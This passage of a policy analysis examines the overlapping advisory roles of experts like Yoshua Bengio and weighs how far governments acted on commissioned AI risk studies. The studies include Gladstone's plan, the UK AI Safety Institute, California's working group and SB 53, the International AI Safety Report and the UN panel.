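- He chaired the International AI Safety Report, with his last documented term ending on 31 March 2026.
- He joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project in July 2025.
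- He sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and co-chairs the UN panel.
- In Canada he has held federal advisory roles since 2019 and chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The UN's *Panel Members* also describes Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded. LawZero leads one of the Alignment Project's 60 projects. Kahl, an essayist who examined answers to questions in the House of Lords, reports that its grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. With the Mila contract, two organisations that Bengio founded have about £1.4 million in funding through British government programmes. Both sums pay for work, and neither is a payment to him.

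According to Kahl, the government replied that the advisory board has no role in selecting grants or making funding decisions. That separation is important, but the reply did not address a Lords member's questions about what interests the board members had declared and whether any had stood aside. It is also unclear whether the board helped write the first call for proposals, which came out on the day the government announced the board's members. This matters because advisers who help decide what a fund is looking for can affect who wins without seeing an application.

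The government was no more open about the Mila contract. The department prepared the conflicts assessment that the Procurement Act 2023 requires, but when asked to publish it or a summary, a minister answered that the act requires only confirmation that the assessment exists.

Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio. His main point is that each office examines only its own decision. A buyer checks a contract and a grant panel checks applications, but nobody has to consider how the roles fit together. He asks each body to consider an adviser's other roles where they are relevant to the job it is giving him, which seems a minimal step and would take an official an afternoon. He doesn't propose an international supervisor of experts.

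The case for appointing Bengio so often is that he is one of the most distinguished scientists in the field, that governments trust him, and that a rule excluding everyone with ties to companies, donors or sponsors would exclude most people who understand the subject. There is also little sign that the money bought his opinions, since he has publicly criticised how the industry trains its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the fund that supports LawZero, but it is unclear whether any of their money reached LawZero.

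The greater risk is that governments count the same view several times. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, they could not tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or a reflection of the panel's membership. Mila says that several of its people contributed to the UN report, and it also had the contract to employ the safety report's writers, so Bengio is not the only link between the two reports.

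Bengio's influence could be tested without private documents. Kahl found no renewal of Bengio's term as chair after March 2026. If Britain appoints a new chair for the next edition but keeps the same secretariat and most of the writers, any large change in the subjects or the confidence of the warnings would be a rough measure of how much depended on him.

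## Which studies governments acted on

The ties between assessors, companies and sponsors matter most when a government acts on what the assessors wrote. California put much of its working group's report into a law, and Britain turned its taskforce into a lasting institute. The influence of the other studies is harder to see, partly because officials can follow advice without saying so.

### Four measures of uptake

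A government can show in four ways that it used a study, and none of them is conclusive:

- It adopts a recommendation. This has the most effect on the world, but it is hard to credit to any one study.
- It cites the study in a law or an official policy. Anyone can check a citation, but officials can add one to a decision they have already made.
- It creates an institution or a budget. Governments rarely spend money for show, though they may trust a team without having used its findings.
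- It commissions the same assessors again. This suggests a satisfied customer, provided that the new work is on the same subject.

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched a large database of policy documents for references to more than 18 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019, and found that only 3.9% were cited even once. This base rate is a low bar for a commissioned study, because at least one government is already interested in it. Citation counts also miss some uses of research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) suggests that officials may consult research and leave it out of the final text.

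The table applies the four measures to each study or team.

| Study or team | Recommendation adopted | Text cited | Institution or budget | Same assessors again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's plan | Not the limit on training; the State Department has not said what it accepted | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, by the Air Force, for flight testing |
| UK taskforce and institute | Developers fixed faults that it found | The prime minister read its letter to senior MPs | A lasting institute | Yes, continuously |
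| International Security Advisory Board | Unclear | Unclear | The board already existed | Yes, on other subjects |
| California working group | Several, in Senate Bill 53 | Senate Bill 53 names the group and its report | A state system for reporting AI incidents | The law gives the yearly review to a state department |
| International AI Safety Report | It recommends no policies | California's report and a legislative analysis cite it | A secretariat without a permanent home | Yes, with the same chair |
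| UN panel | Too early to say | Too early to say | The UN created it before it reported | Members serve until February 2029 |

### Gladstone's plan and the Air Force contract

The State Department wanted Gladstone's study to help a bureau decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The outcome is not publicly known, and Time got no reply when it asked whether the bureau had added AI. The bureau could have made proper use of the study and still decided against adding AI, but it may not have made a decision at all.

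Greg Allen thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs, and so far no American law forbids a company from training a model above a set amount of compute. Mark Beall's political committee wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, but Congress did not.

Some of Gladstone's other ideas resemble things the government did. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, took on part of the work Gladstone proposed for an AI Observatory. But the Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, before Gladstone delivered its plan, so the plan can't have prompted it. Gladstone's earlier briefings might have helped, along with those of many other people.

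Gladstone's next large award came from the Air Force, which gave the firm a contract called "Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence" on 20 June 2025. The Air Force places orders under the contract as it needs them, and HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025) lists a spending ceiling of $4,999,999 over three years. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*, a later database entry for the same contract, shows a single order for about $570,000, more than twice what the State Department offered for the whole risk study.

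Gladstone's Air Force contract is not evidence that the government took up the plan's advice on risk. The Air Force had no part in commissioning the plan, and the contract is for work on testing aircraft. Gladstone was the only bidder in an open competition, so the Air Force did not choose it over anyone else. Federal Compass also describes the firm's federal work as mostly education and training for the Air Force, which makes it more likely that the contract grew out of that relationship. The contract does show that the firm could still win federal work after proposing prison terms for publishing AI models.

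### From the working group's report to Senate Bill 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, 104 days after his working group published its final report. The law makes developers of the largest models disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

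The legislature acknowledged the working group in the findings that open the law and explain its purpose. In the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), the legislature praises the group's "sound principles" in finding (c) and refers to its report in finding (o). Five more findings repeat the group's principles almost word for word. Finding (i), for example, repeats Bommasani and colleagues' statement that "adverse event reporting systems enable monitoring" of AI's effects after release, but changes "adverse event" to "incident".

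The more important change is in finding (h), which copies the group's list of key instruments for transparency but leaves out third-party evaluations. Legislators also removed the bill's requirement for independent audits.

Legislative findings impose no duties, so a law's operative clauses are a better test of whether legislators acted on a study. The most detailed comparison is *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that goes through the bill topic by topic. The table draws on this analysis, the law and the group's report.

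| What the group advised | What Senate Bill 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what tools like search engines already pose | Leaves out harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form | Close |
| Make developers disclose their safety and security practices and their testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model | Close |
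| Require incident reports from developers and invite them from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Close |
| Oversee models that companies use internally | Large developers send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Close |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and people who are not employees | Protects reports of specific and substantial danger, but only from employees who work on such risks | Partial |
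| Use training compute as a first filter and avoid generic limits based on a company's size | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Mixed |
| Support independent evaluation and protect outside researchers who test models | Large developers say how far outside evaluators took part | Weak |

The clearest sign that the law borrowed from the working group is a clause requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to work out, and whether an outsider can verify it. The working group had compared thresholds by the same three criteria in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

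However, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, but now the legislature must adopt any update. The group had asked for a way to adapt thresholds over time, and a yearly report that legislators may ignore only weakly meets that request.

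Senate Bill 53's disclosure rules also cover only three of the five areas where the group had said the public needed more information: safety practices, security practices and testing before release. The bill doesn't make developers explain where their training data came from, which another California law partly covers, or report how people use their models. The group had found that developers disclosed least about use, scoring an average of 15% in that area on the transparency index that Bommasani led.

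The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the law, also used the report. They quoted its warning against limits based on a company's size and complained that the revenue limit would exempt small companies with dangerous models. The objection was partly fair. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still have to report incidents and publish a short notice about each model, so revenue affects only how extensive their duties are. But the law does not cover capable models trained with less compute, and the legislature admitted in finding (n) that such models might need further legislation.

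To meet industry objections, legislators removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others and brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations (CalMatters transcript). The new disclosure duties for small developers did bring it closer. But the committee's analysis says the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and removing them took the bill further from the report.

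### How much credit the working group deserves

The timing suggests that the report influenced the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's first version, from early 2025, was largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he announced amendments that expanded the bill. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, said at the time that the amendments would write the report's recommendations into law.

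Wiener had proposed most of the ideas before the group's report, though. His Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that reappears in the new law. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, does not include CalCompute among the provisions it credits to the report.

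New York gives a rough idea of what might have happened in California without a working group. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, with similar rules on safety frameworks, whistleblowers and incidents but much higher penalties. The California committee's analysis lists three provisions of Senate Bill 53 that the New York bill lacked: reports on each released model, an internal channel for employees' concerns, and a yearly review of the law's definitions. The group had recommended the reports and the channel. Senate Bill 1047 already had a way to update which models it covered, so only the criteria for the review look borrowed from the group. Those criteria, the reports and the channel are the changes that the group's report most likely caused.

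The report probably affected the politics of SB 53 more than its content. Newsom had rejected Wiener's last bill, and a report that he had requested gave him a respectable reason to sign the next one. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office says the law "builds on recommendations" from the report, and Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group. The group's three leaders said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the law adopts key elements of the report.

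### The British institute

The British government made its taskforce a permanent institute about seven months before the team published any test results, so the institute's existence shows that ministers wanted a testing team, not that its tests persuaded them. The institute's survival is better evidence that it was useful. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 could have closed it as a Conservative project, but kept it, renamed it and narrowed its focus.

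Companies made the clearest use of the institute's tests when they fixed faults it had found in their models. In government, Andy Burnham relied on the institute's forecasts, not its test results, when he argued for an international agreement on AI. Developers will remain best placed to act on the tests until Parliament gives somebody the power to stop a model's release.

### The international reports

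Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the UK government promised in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* that the report would support decision-makers, and said that more than 30 countries had mandated it. This was a hope about how the report would be used. A line in a summit declaration, law or national strategy that followed one of the report's findings would be stronger evidence that governments acted on it.

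Some of the report's language did reach California. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it, and the committee's analysis of Senate Bill 53 uses the same definition. The analysis also quotes the report's passage on the "evidence dilemma" and sets out its three groups of risks: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption to the job market. Finding (j) of the law says that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". It omits systemic risks, which makes sense in a law about disasters.

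The report is not allowed to recommend policy, but it probably contributed to the terms used in the law. Its influence was indirect, through a state panel that had relied on it for much of its evidence. Legislators' staff could also quote the report without seeming to take sides on the bill, because it endorsed no policy.

The British government has commissioned the same chair again for the 2026 edition. IISD, a research institute that works on sustainable development, wrote in a summary that the 2026 report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. The report's rules exclude policy advice, but IISD evidently read it as making recommendations.

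The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, so it has had little time to influence anyone. António Guterres has already used the report to support his call for common rules, but he had wanted an international body for AI for years before it came out.

### The State Department's advisory board

The effects of the International Security Advisory Board's AI study are the hardest to see. Under the notice that the U.S. State Department issued for later studies, the board sends its recommendations to the secretary of state through the under secretary for arms control. The AI study therefore went first to Bonnie Jenkins, who held that post and had requested it. She or her staff could have used it in a briefing or a negotiating position without outsiders knowing.

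The three later studies, on other subjects, show that Jenkins found the board useful in general. They are weaker evidence about the AI study, because a standing board with an active sponsor can expect further requests anyway.

A later policy that matched one of the board's recommendations would not prove that the recommendation had influenced it. The board's members had often spent their careers on the same problems as the officials they advised, so the two groups could easily have reached the same view separately.

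### Why some studies did better

Six cases are too few to distinguish between the possible explanations, particularly since the favourable conditions tended to occur together. California, for example, had well-known assessors, moderate advice, a willing governor and no change of government. Differences within a single case are more informative.

The assessors' standing probably helped persuade governments to act. Newsom could point to a former judge and two leading computer scientists, while the State Department's contractor was a company of four people. But the advisory board's members had held senior posts, and there is far less public evidence of government action on their study than on California's. The British taskforce also became a permanent body before it had much of a track record.

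There is little direct evidence on how policymakers weigh the source of advice on AI, and surveys of their opinions on AI don't show whose evidence they believe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, and reports only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies like self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

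*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that people cite in public comments on federal AI policy. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. Businesses did not supply more technical information or cite formal literature more often. If officials do prefer academic panels, this may be partly because academics bring them more evidence, and not only because of their titles. But the study measures only what reaches regulators, who may give a company's short comment more weight than a professor's long one.

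The boldness of the advice clearly affected which proposals survived in California. The working group and the governor stayed the same throughout, but the group's disclosure rules survived the negotiations, while legislators dropped its audits. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the disclosure rules would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The audits would have cost more and might have let outsiders contradict a company's account of its own safety.

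The boldness of Gladstone's plan is a weaker explanation for why the State Department has not publicly endorsed it. The plan also contained inexpensive proposals, such as training officials and writing contingency plans for an AI emergency. The department could have endorsed those and rejected the ban on large training runs, but it has not publicly done either.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a less flattering reason why governments tend to follow cautious advice. They argue that governments that demand very strong evidence before regulating can neglect some risks altogether, and that talk of "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 partly fits this account. He said the bill was not informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, asked for a study, and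 signed a weaker law a year later. But he also wrote in the veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The law he signed also makes companies produce evidence about their models, which is close to what Casper and colleagues think regulation should do first.

The American change of government in January 2025 cannot explain everything that happened to the federal studies. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the under secretary's post went to Thomas DiNanno, who appeared before the Senate in March 2026 with the statement *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026). Any slow work on either study may well have stopped when the officials who had ordered it left. But the Biden administration had time to announce a decision on either study, since Gladstone delivered its plan almost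 eleven months before the inauguration and the advisory board finished about fifteen months before it.

The change in Washington may even have helped in California, where the governor's office justified Senate Bill 53 partly by the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy.

The best explanation for these cases is whether the sponsor wanted to act and had the power to. Newsom wanted a law he could sign, and Sunak wanted a testing body to announce before his summit and could fund one. The bureau that paid Gladstone could have added AI to its list of risks, but it lacked the power to carry out most of Gladstone's plan, no matter how much its officials agreed with it.

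We can test this explanation with the advisory board's AI study. Jenkins had asked for the study and had authority over much of its subject, so we would expect her office to have used it. If the department's files showed that nobody did, the sponsor's wish to act would look much less important.

If sponsors mostly use studies to do what they already wanted, a study has less influence than its citations suggest. The best evidence of influence would be a sponsor changing course after reading one. Newsom comes closest, because he signed a frontier AI law a year after vetoing another. But he had written in his veto message that he agreed with Wiener that safety rules were needed, so the report may have changed what kind of law he would accept more than whether he wanted one.
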